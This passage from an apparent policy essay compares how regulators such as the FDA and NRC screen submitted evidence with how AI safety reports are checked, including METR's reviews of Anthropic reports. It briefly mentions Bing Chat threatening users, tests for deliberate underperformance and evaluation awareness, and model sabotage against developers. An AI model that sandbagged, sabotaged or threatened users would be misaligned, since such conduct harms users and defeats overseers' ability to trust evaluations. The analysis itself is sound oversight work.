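*Request for Correction of Information Contained in the Atrazine Environmental Risk Assessment* (2002) shows how companies and trade groups can use this procedure against a warning. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, which had lobbied for the Act, filed it with Kansas corn growers and a coalition of over 1,000 farming groups. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had described experiments in which very low concentrations of the weedkiller atrazine gave frogs abnormal sex organs. The agency had also written that there was no conclusive evidence that atrazine harmed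 the frogs' reproduction, and had called for more tests.

The petitioners argued that no validated test for such hormonal effects existed, so EPA should state that there was "no reliable evidence" of them. They added that the controversy was already making it harder for growers to use atrazine. They were right about the tests, since EPA had acknowledged that none of the proposed methods was approved for regulatory use. But their conclusion doesn't follow, because an unvalidated test may still be more likely to find abnormalities if atrazine causes them than if it doesn't. The lack of validated tests would equally undermine a claim that atrazine has no hormonal effects, yet the petitioners wanted EPA to correct only its statements about possible harm.

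*Data Quality Cases and Decisions Begin to Mount* (Moulton, 2003), a critic's account of the dispute, reports that EPA rejected both the wording and the rule behind it. The agency said it would not reject data merely because researchers had not followed an approved protocol, provided the data permitted sound scientific judgement. But it conceded that hormonal disruption should not yet be a "regulatory endpoint", meaning an effect on which it would base restrictions.

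The petitioners claimed victory, quoting that concession in Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Data Quality Act* (2004) as proof that EPA agreed with them. Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *EPA Agrees With CRE's Atrazine Data Quality Act Petition* (2003) reported that the agency later found no evidence of a consistent, reproducible effect on amphibian development. That finding supports the petitioners' doubts about the frog experiments, but not their rule. EPA had arranged for a scientific panel to review new studies, which would have been harder to justify if the agency had already declared that there was no reliable evidence of a problem. The dispute over atrazine continued, and EPA (2019) declined to consider a later challenge from the same group.

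Defenders of the Act say that bad information leads to bad rules. The chair of a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives argued that government should rely on the best information when its decisions affect millions of citizens and thousands of businesses. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness adds that peer review creates only a presumption, which others can rebut, that a study is reliable enough for regulation. The law also applies to both sides, at least formally. According to *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities*, a company's own studies must meet the same standards if an agency relies on them for a decision.

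Critics object to how people use the Act. Shapiro (2005) told Congress that it caused delay and diverted agencies from other work. The Center for Progressive Reform complained that petitioners used it to prevent action when information was incomplete, not when it was poor. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chemical Industry Pressures EPA to Protect Herbicide, not Wildlife* notes that Jim Tozzi of the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, who signed the atrazine petition, had drafted the Act.

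The available figures partly support the critics. In 2006 GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, counted 80 substantive requests over two years, more than half of them from businesses and trade groups. Agencies took between a month and more than two years to resolve such requests. Petitioners appealed 39 initial decisions, and 8 of those appeals led to changes. In a later GAO count, trade associations and advocacy organisations filed 50 of 87 requests and private citizens filed 16. These figures suggest that people with money at stake will make the most use of an even-handed procedure, because they can afford to. The figures do not show that the requests were wrong, and GAO could not determine the Act's overall impact on agencies.

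### Evidence that nobody gathers

A strict standard for warnings can also leave fewer warnings to assess. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this argument about AI regulation in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They first argue that the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the risks. Developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and an unprecedented harm has no record to study. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded.

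Companies also have a reason to avoid creating evidence of danger. Casper and colleagues cite common legal advice that warns engineers against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use what they wrote in court. If regulators wait for proof of danger before they require developers to investigate and report it, they may never get that proof.

To escape this circle, Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which covers what a developer may do with its systems, from "process" regulation, which covers how it does its work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner. They propose 15 process rules for AI, including registration of the most advanced models, independent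 risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Casper and colleagues disagree with Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Their positions are closer than they look, because both allow low-burden, reversible measures on weaker evidence, but they disagree about which measures are low-burden. Casper and colleagues say that if a registration rule covered too many models, the burden of the extra paperwork would be "practically negligible". They don't measure that burden, and it may matter more to a small developer than to Google.

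Passing on every alarm also causes problems. A company that ran ten independent tests, each with the 10% false alarm rate from the earlier example, would get at least one alarm for 65% of its harmless models. Executives who received every alarm would soon stop reading them carefully. Mulloy gave a similar reason for not calling Aldrich about the O-rings, saying that his project worked through many problems that never went further up. Every large organisation needs such a filter, but Mulloy's failed because it removed a warning that most of the contractor's engineers supported, along with the fact that they had ever recommended against launch.

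A company can lose less from false alarms by matching its response to the strength of the warning. Suppose a follow-up test would reliably reveal the danger, at a loss of 0.1 units. The test is worth running once the chance of danger exceeds 0.2%, a tenth of the threshold for a delay. A warning too weak to justify delaying a release can therefore still justify a follow-up test.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

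AI developers have already taken precautions against dangers they had not established. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model's abilities required them. Its policy called for these protections if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The lack of a good enough reassurance was therefore sufficient to require the protections, even without a warning.

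Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections. The full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), says the company began preparing them anyway because it believed its next models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold. This gave it time to test and improve the protections before they became necessary.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

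Comparing the harm from each possible error explains why these decisions were reasonable. Anthropic's filters targeted a narrow class of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They required moderate extra computing and occasionally blocked a legitimate question, and the company could remove them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Since unnecessary safeguards would do little harm, even a small chance of danger justifies them. Both companies still released their products, so neither case shows that a developer would accept a long delay on equally thin evidence.

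A precautionary rating can confuse people who read it later. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one that it treated as if it had. The ratings of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent record what the companies could not rule out, so they are not proof that the models could help make a weapon. A developer that gives a precautionary rating should say when it expects to find out what the model can do, or it may leave the precaution in place for years without finding out.

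### How a lenient screen could be abused

The strongest case for holding warnings to the same standard as reassurances is that some people would benefit from false warnings. A rival company might want to slow a competitor's launch, and a team inside the company might want the launch budget for its own project. If reviewers let through any warning that could push the chance of danger above 2%, these people could hold up a harmless model with very little evidence and without losing anything themselves.

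Admitting bad warnings would also weaken the honest ones. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the chance of danger from 1% to 5.7%. Suppose that opponents would raise an alarm about half of all models whatever the test found, and that the reviewer can't tell their alarms from the others. An alarm is then only 1.45 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, and raises the chance of danger to just 1.4%. That is below the threshold, so the company should release the model despite the alarm, and an honest warning no longer changes the decision.

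A lenient rule for warnings would also encourage arguments about what counts as a warning. GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores in Apollo's check for deliberate underperformance reassure readers who fear that the model hides its abilities, but could worry those who fear what it can do. A reviewer who asks the same questions about every result doesn't have to decide whether it is a warning or a reassurance.

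These questions concern what the person observed, on which system, and whether somebody else can examine the record. Boisjoly had good answers to them. He had inspected the damaged parts, brought photographs to the meeting, explained how cold could cause the damage and admitted what he couldn't quantify. A rival repeating an anonymous rumour, with no logs, would not have good answers. Holding warnings and reassurances to the same standard therefore need not silence engineers like him, as long as the standard requires sound evidence rather than proof of danger.

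Even if warnings and reassurances face the same check, they can be treated differently when they fail it. A reassurance that fails no longer supports the release, but a warning that fails can still go to decision-makers with its defect stated and prompt an inexpensive follow-up test. A rival who raised a false alarm could then do little more than make the company pay for that test. The company could deter abuse further by punishing people whose warnings turn out to be wrong, but this would also deter honest engineers who have good reasons for concern but, like Boisjoly, can't put a number on it.

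## How regulators screen a submission before they review it

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must send evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and one that wants to change how it runs a nuclear reactor must send evidence to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Before the agency's scientists review that evidence in detail, staff decide whether the application is fit to review, following written rules and a deadline. The new AI laws also require developers to submit or publish evidence, but they mostly omit this step.

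### The first 60 days of a drug application

FDA calls this screening step "filing". The federal regulation in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* gives the agency 60 days after it receives a new drug application to decide whether to file it. Filing means FDA has made a "threshold determination" that the application is complete enough for a substantive review, and it starts a 180-day period for that review. The company can't sell the drug until FDA approves it, so any delay at this stage keeps the drug off the market longer.

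FDA may refuse to file an application for several reasons, including these:

- The application form is missing or unfinished, the format is wrong, or part of the file is in another language without an accurate translation.
- The application lacks, "on its face", information that the law requires.
- There is no environmental assessment and no adequate explanation of why the company doesn't need one.
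- The company hasn't stated whether its laboratory studies followed FDA's standards, or whether its human studies followed the rules on ethical review and informed consent.
- The company already has approval for the same drug.

The agency must refuse if the product belongs under a different licensing law, or if exclusive marketing rights bar the application.

FDA must give the reason for a refusal in writing. The company can then fix the application and resubmit it. If FDA refused on one of its optional grounds, the company can instead request an informal conference within 30 days, and afterwards insist that the agency file the application "over protest" and review it as it stands. FDA's screen can therefore delay evidence but can't permanently keep it from the reviewers, whereas a judge who excludes an expert normally keeps the testimony from the jury altogether.

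FDA's *Refuse to File* (2017), guidance that the agency still lists as a draft, explains that staff set aside problems a company can probably fix before the deadline and concentrate on complex ones that it can't. Doubts about the quality of the science, which FDA calls review issues, normally wait for the full review, but some of them can make an application incomplete. For example, a company may offer a single trial as proof that its drug works after FDA told it that one trial would not be enough. If the company's justification is inadequate, FDA can refuse to file the application. Someone has to judge whether the justification is adequate, so a checklist isn't enough for this part of the screening.

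The FDA can also split an application, accepting the part about one disease for review and refusing the part about another. A reviewer of AI safety evidence could do the same with a report that contains good evidence about biology and an unusable cybersecurity test.

### What happened to 98 refused applications

FDA usually can't publish its refusal letters while a drug is unapproved, so outsiders have seen few of them. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues could read them all because they worked at the agency. Their paper, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021), covers 2,475 applications from 2008 to 2017. Of these, 1,180 were for new drug products, and the rest were for new uses of approved drugs or new groups of patients. FDA refused 98 of the applications (4%) in 103 letters.

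FDA gave 644 reasons in those letters, of which 84.5% were scientific. Manufacturing and quality accounted for 125, safety for 102 and efficacy for 94. The other 100 reasons, which were not scientific, concerned legal matters or how the company had organised the file. A check for completeness can therefore catch serious gaps in the evidence, such as a missing safety analysis. In 27 letters, FDA pointed out that the company had ignored advice it received before applying, most often about trial design.

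Companies resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications, after a median of about six months, and 38 of those had won approval by July 2019. They had not resubmitted another 37, typically about six years after the first refusal. Four companies made FDA file their applications over protest, and none of the four won approval. Chahal and colleagues suggest that protesting may not be worthwhile, but four cases are weak evidence. By the formula used earlier for tests that never succeed, zero approvals out of four is compatible with a success rate as high as 53%.

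We can't tell from these figures how often FDA refused a file it should have accepted, because a good drug whose maker gave up after the letter would look the same in the data as a bad one. It is also uncertain how much delay the refusals caused. The resubmitted drugs that won approval did so a median of 784 days after the original application. Chahal and colleagues put this at roughly 16 to 18 months longer than the average for applications reviewed in 2018, but they had no matched comparison group, and weak applications might have taken longer anyway.

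Companies seldom told the public about a refusal. They disclosed 16 of the 103 letters, never in full, and mentioned 35 of the 644 reasons. Companies publicly traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, and private companies disclosed one of 35. FDA later posted redacted copies of 29 letters with the approval documents, a median of 34 months after sending them. As of July 2019, 66 letters remained undisclosed. The agency's transparency report had recommended in 2010 that it publish refusals when it issues them, but it had not done so by the time of the study. If an AI regulator also kept refusals confidential, a developer could announce that it had submitted its safety evidence and never mention that the regulator had sent it back.

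### Checking an application to change a reactor

NRC calls its equivalent an acceptance review. *Acceptance Review Procedures*, an undated NRC draft, describes the steps. It appears to be an early version of LIC-109, the reactor licensing instruction that a later NRC guide says to follow, so the current version may differ in detail.

Staff check whether an application "reasonably appears" to contain enough technical information, in scope and depth, for them to complete a detailed review within an appropriate time. The draft sets a goal of 30 days to decide this for most requests, such as licence amendments, and allows 60 days for topical reports, which cover methods that applicants can then cite in their own files.

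A project manager and technical specialists share the screening. The manager checks that the company has submitted the request under oath and included any exemption it needs. The manager also checks whether the request uses guidance that the NRC hasn't approved or promises to send an essential calculation later. A request that depends on another undecided request has to wait.

The specialists look for missing analyses, such as a study of what would happen if the reactor lost its coolant, and for obvious, significant problems in the analyses submitted. One rough indicator is how many questions come up on a first reading. They also check whether the company used an approved method within the limits NRC set for it, and whether any precedent it cites applies. The check on methods resembles the forensic council's idea of validity as applied.

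The review can then end in one of three ways:

- NRC accepts the application. Smaller gaps become questions for the detailed review.
- Staff tell the company what is missing and set a deadline for a supplement. The draft treats information as readily available if the company can typically supply it within 10 to 15 days.
- NRC returns the application with a letter that identifies its deficiencies.

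If a defect is so serious that staff can't finish the check, they stop and return the file. Their letter must say that they didn't review other parts of the file, which may also be deficient, so the company can't take silence about those parts as approval. A reviewer of AI safety evidence who rejects a report because of a broken scorer should add the same warning.

NRC has similar procedures for other kinds of application. NRC's *Acceptance Review Process*, a 2009 instruction for spent nuclear fuel that is also marked as a draft, allows up to 60 days for screening and normally gives a company 15 days to supply missing information. In 2016, NRC found that Waste Control Specialists, which wanted to build a storage facility for spent fuel, had not supplied enough information for a technical review. ExchangeMonitor's *WCS’ Spent Fuel Storage License Application Data Not Sufficient* (2016) reports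 that the company applied on 28 April and that NRC wrote to it on 22 June, 55 days later.

The NRC can be more flexible about completeness. Fermi America sent the first part of an application for a new nuclear plant in June 2025 and the second on 20 August. According to ExchangeMonitor (2025), the NRC's acceptance letter came on 5 September, although the company still planned to submit the site-specific parts. Accepting an application in stages lets staff start sooner, but they then need to track what hasn't arrived.

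NRC has also questioned whether the procedure is worth the effort. *Effectiveness Review of LIC-109 for Acceptance Reviews* (Bloom, 2015) set out a plan to examine past acceptance reviews and then either modify or eliminate LIC-109. NRC kept the procedure, but the timetables may have changed since, because an executive order now sets maximum periods for licensing decisions and, as NRC notes, directs the agency to adopt shorter deadlines where appropriate.

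### Five parts worth copying

The two agencies deal with very different products, but their procedures have much the same parts:

| Part | FDA's filing review | NRC's acceptance review |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Grounds listed in a federal regulation | Criteria in a staff instruction |
| Deadline | 60 days | A goal of 30 or 60 days, depending on the application |
| Written reason | A letter that states the ground for refusal | A letter that identifies the deficiencies |
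| Chance to repair | Resubmit, or in most cases insist on a full review | Supplement the file by a deadline, or apply again |
| Record | A letter that usually stays confidential | A documented decision, which NRC has sometimes put online |

These parts address some of the worries about giving a reviewer power over a release. Published criteria make it harder for a reviewer to invent a new demand for a model they dislike. A deadline prevents the reviewer from blocking the model by doing nothing. If a developer gets a written reason and a chance to repair the file, a mistaken refusal delays the release without ending it. The record lets others check later whether the reviewer treated similar files alike.

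FDA's filing over protest would also suit a company that worries about unaccountable reviewers. The developer could insist that its evidence be flagged instead of excluded, and the decision-maker would then receive both the evidence and the reviewer's objection. A developer that used this option often would leave a record that a board or regulator could examine.

Both agencies also talk to companies before they apply. FDA agrees with the makers of certain new drugs on what a complete application will contain. NRC offers a voluntary readiness assessment, which doesn't commit the agency to accepting the application. In AI, a similar meeting could settle a test's design before the developer spends weeks running the test.

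### Complete files and sound ones

A file is complete if it contains everything the reviewer asked for, and sound if its contents can support the claim. For the biology test in which the search tool crashed on every question, a developer could submit the score, the prompts, the number of attempts and full logs. That file would be complete but worthless as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

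At this stage, FDA and NRC mainly check that a submission is complete. The spent-fuel instruction states that acceptance "does not determine the technical correctness" of a company's methods. Both agencies go a little further when the problem is obvious, as when FDA rejects a weak excuse for a missing trial or NRC notices that a company has used a method outside its approved limits. But neither certifies that the evidence is sound. A threshold review does assess soundness, which is harder, so FDA's screening is not a threshold review in this sense, even though its regulation uses the word "threshold" for the decision.

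These agencies can use a light check at filing because their own specialists then have months to find the flaws in any unsound study that gets through. The spent-fuel instruction proposed measuring how well the screen worked by counting the applications NRC denied after a full review. A high number would be a sign that staff were missing fatal flaws at the start. An AI regulator that did only the completeness check would have no later review to catch its mistakes, and no way to count them.

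A checklist can still help show whether a study is sound if it includes the right items. FDA's rule on laboratory studies is a good model. A company may include a study that didn't follow the agency's standards, but it has to say so and briefly explain why. For AI tests, a regulator could require developers to report the result of a positive control, which is the same test run on a model known to have the ability. A clerk can check whether the result is in the file. It takes a specialist to judge whether the control was a good one, but the developer would at least have had to run it, and a developer that did would have noticed that the search tool was crashing.

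The same approach would work for most of the foundations discussed earlier. The form could include questions about which version the developer tested, whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out, how many attempts failed for technical reasons, and who looked for signs of evaluation awareness. Developers could answer falsely, but a false answer to a direct question is easier to punish than an omission from a general summary.

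The danger is that people will treat acceptance as approval. An NRC proposal would give acceptance more practical weight. A company could begin building a nuclear plant once the agency had docketed its licence application (formally accepted it for review), provided it also met conditions on safety, security and environmental review. When something valuable depends on acceptance, applicants have more reason to argue over it and staff face more pressure to grant it. The same pressure would fall on a check designed to catch missing pages if an AI developer could release a model as soon as a regulator logged its report.

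### What Europe asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to giving a regulator a proper submission. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The developer submits a Model Report for each of these models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

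The report describes the model, explains why the developer thinks its risks are acceptable, and documents the tests and safeguards. The code also sets standards for the soundness of the tests. They should measure what they are meant to measure, other people should be able to reproduce them, and the developer should try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. However, the developer is the first to check whether its tests meet these standards.

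The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which helps officials spot common faults. Suppose a tool crashed in a third of the runs. The chance that none of the five samples would show a crash is (2/3)^5, or about 13%, so an official who read them would probably notice the problem. If the fault affected only 5% of the runs, that chance would be 77%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would need to do so for a claim about a rare event.

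The developer has to submit the report by the time it puts the model on the market. In some circumstances it can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Nobody at the AI Office has to read or approve the report before customers start using the model. An official who found a fatal flaw the following week couldn't refuse to file the report in FDA's sense, because the model would already have been released.

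The Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include giving incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The Commission can use these powers to make a developer fix a bad file, but officials must first notice the problems.

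### What the American states ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on publication. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require any official to check the evidence before a release, and it has no procedure for sending a report back.

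New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped that ban and brought the law much closer to California's. They also created an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office's staff could eventually check files, but the law doesn't require developers to wait for that check before releasing a model.

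Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the law largely follows California's and New York's. Developers must issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026). A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

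According to DLA Piper (2026), the developer makes any redactions to the audit report that the law permits, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, and sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must also publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. By contrast, the EU's code gives the AI Office a report without redactions unless national security law requires them. A state official who wanted to mark a sample of transcripts again would probably have to ask for them separately.

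The Illinois audit covers compliance, so it could miss a flawed test. DLA Piper says the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people have the power to carry out the framework. It also notes that the law doesn't define "internal controls". The audit is annual, so it may also come long after a model's release.

Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 focused on who does the checking. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models or developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm. The private organisations would have done the screening, and the state would have checked only those organisations. AB 1405 proposed a public register that AI auditors would have to join before doing certain audits, and a way for people to report auditors'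 misconduct. It addressed auditors' conduct and would not have created a file for the state to accept or refuse.

| Law or bill | Who receives the evidence | Must anyone check it before release? | Can a defective file go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | The AI Office | No | There is no formal return, but the Commission can demand what is missing |
| California's SB 53 | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | No | No procedure, but the attorney general can seek penalties |
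| New York's RAISE Act | The public and a new state office | No | No procedure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The public, the attorney general and the emergency agency | No; an auditor checks compliance every year from 2028 | Apparently no procedure |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | A private certifying body | Only if the developer wants the certificate | The body could withhold the certificate |
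| California's AB 1405, as introduced | The company under audit | No | The bill doesn't cover this |

Under the laws already passed, a company can send a regulator a report that omits the number of trials and put the model on sale the same day. The reports are still of some use. Journalists, researchers and rival companies can read the public ones and complain about obvious gaps, and the threat of a penalty discourages lies. But outsiders can't check the raw logs, and a summary can mislead without making a false statement that a prosecutor could use.

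### Making release wait

Some people want governments to vet models before release. In testimony to the U.S. Senate in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. A company that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

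The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the government run its own tests, which would make regulators less dependent on the developer's results. Regulators would still need a threshold review, because government tests need checking too. The bill makes release conditional on taking part in the testing programme, which is less demanding than FDA's rule that a company must wait for approval.

The usual objection is that agencies lack staff who understand AI evaluations well enough to find flaws in them, and those people can often earn far more at the companies they would be checking. An understaffed agency might hold up harmless models for months, or approve files that nobody had read properly. Approving unread files could be worse than requiring no approval at all, since the public would think the government had checked.

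Finding enough specialists would probably be harder than handling the number of applications. The drug applications in the study by Chahal and colleagues arrived at about 250 a year, and only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. Drug makers also pay fees that help fund FDA's reviews, and AI developers could do the same, but fees don't produce people with years of experience running these tests.

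A shortage of staff is partly a reason to screen. FDA and NRC both justify their checks as saving specialists' time. NRC complains that when critical information is missing, staff spend an "inordinate" amount of time gathering it and other applicants have to wait. A small team with a well-designed checklist could return AI reports that lacked basic facts about a test and save its few experts for the rest. Those experts could examine every model close to a capability threshold and a random sample of the others, so that no developer could be sure of escaping a full check.

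Speed is a harder problem. FDA allows 60 days for filing and 180 for review, about eight months in total. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and had given its successor to outside testers by June. A regulator that took as long as FDA would often decide after the developer had moved on to another model. A completeness check for AI should therefore take days, and the regulator should agree on the contents of the file during testing.

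A screening system also needs a rule for what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. A drug company can't sell a new drug without approval, so it has to wait. Under the AI laws now in place, a developer can release its model if the regulator doesn't respond. A legislature could set a different default for each kind of model, so that one well below every threshold could be released when the deadline passes, while one that may have reached a dangerous level would have to wait for an answer. Which default applied would depend on the developer's own tests, so an official would have to check those tests before applying the lenient one.

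## What outside reviews of AI safety reports have found

No AI law requires anyone to check the safety evidence before a model is released, so outside groups have examined developers' safety reports most closely. METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's reports, and a separate team has reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case. All four reviews appeared after the model was on the market, but they still show what kinds of defects a reader can find in these documents, and how early.

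### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 considered, among other dangers, whether its models could automate scientific research. A model that did researchers' work could speed up dangerous fields, including the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Claude Opus 4.6, or from any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the argument, which had four steps:

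1. Nobody could easily turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. The model therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best and serves as an early indicator for other fields, so the model can't automate those either.
4. The risk is therefore very low.

Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company based the first step mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as those who put it at 45%. Even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low, because all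 16 might have believed it was 45%.

At first, three employees answered that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five people directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person's reply as a no, and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought an accurate summary would say that one participant had not directly answered, and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

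Following up on only the worrying answers corrects mistakes in one direction. Nobody followed up with the 11 staff who answered "unlikely". If a quarter of the staff had misread the question, about three of those 11 would have misread it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, the next of Anthropic's safety levels. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, since it had found in its own trials with software developers that it is hard to get reliable answers about AI's effect on people's work.

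As in the *Joiner* case, the conclusion went further than the evidence supported. Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic gave no explicit reason to expect AI to automate AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thinks AI research probably would be automated first, but wanted to see an argument for it. Second, Anthropic considered only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people just chose the direction.

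### Inadequate evidence for a conclusion METR accepted

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. METR agreed partly because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and some details of how employees used it, which METR found helpful but insufficient without the outside evidence.

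METR gives each major claim two ratings, one for whether the developer explains its evidence clearly and one for whether the reasoning supports the claim. It separately says whether it agrees with the claim.

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | METR found no problems, or only minor ones that are unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion |
| Significant issue(s) | At least one problem creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the key conclusion |
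| Critical issue(s) | At least one problem is serious enough that METR significantly disagrees with the key conclusion |

METR rated the 50% answer option and the miscounted reply as significant, the small number of participants as minor, and nothing as critical. Under these definitions, however, a flaw is rated less serious if someone finds other evidence for the conclusion, even if the developer fixes nothing. METR acknowledges that without outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and called some of the issues critical if the answers had not reassured it.

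The scale therefore suits a reviewer who wants to know whether the model is safe. It can mislead a threshold reviewer, who has to ask whether the evidence in the file can support the claim. Someone who glanced at the ratings would see "significant" beside "agree" and might think the report had passed. METR (2026) avoids this confusion in its summary of the original review by saying that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

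The distinction matters because some of the outside evidence, such as months of uneventful public use, could not have existed when Anthropic decided to release the model.

The dates show how late the review came:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 |
| 6 March | Anthropic gives METR a private document with more evidence, and the review begins |
| 25 March | METR sends Anthropic a list of disagreements |
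| 14 April | METR sends a draft of its review |
| 27 April | METR sends two versions: one of the report as it stands, and one that assumes Anthropic will make certain corrections |
| 8 May | METR publishes both |

The review took nine weeks from start to publication. By the end of April, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review applied to.

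### What an earlier check would have changed

A reviewer who read the questionnaire before Anthropic sent it out could have spotted the problem with the lowest answer option in a few minutes. It would have been easy to fix. METR suggests adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

If the reviewer had arrived after the survey but before Anthropic's leaders saw the result, the repair would have taken longer, but probably only days. The reviewer could have read all 16 answers, found the missing one and asked Anthropic to repeat the question with better options. Anthropic could have followed up with everyone, not just the five. It would also have had to defend extending its claim from AI research to other fields, or limit the claim to AI research.

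Anthropic probably would not have made a different decision, since METR accepts the conclusion and Anthropic had other evidence it could have put in the report. But its leaders would have known how little they could learn from the survey, and they might have learned more from a better one. If several employees had put the chance at 20%, for example, "very low" would have been hard to defend. The benefit would grow with later models, because Anthropic expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

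The survey also shows how an error can spread. Anthropic had used the same 16 answers in a different report on Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed first. METR wrote in that review that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones, but Anthropic's later correspondence showed that one of them never had. Although METR had been sceptical of the follow-up from the start, it repeated the miscount because it was working from a summary.

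### METR's two reviews of sabotage reports

The other two reviews cover reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's wishes, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The first report covers Anthropic's deployed models as of summer 2025. Anthropic wrote it as practice for obligations it might later adopt, according to its announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. It published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

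METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes something close to a threshold review. Near the start, METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on and asked the company to confirm them. It followed up on the answers in writing and in calls with staff. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Because Anthropic revised its report and answered questions along the way, the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new.

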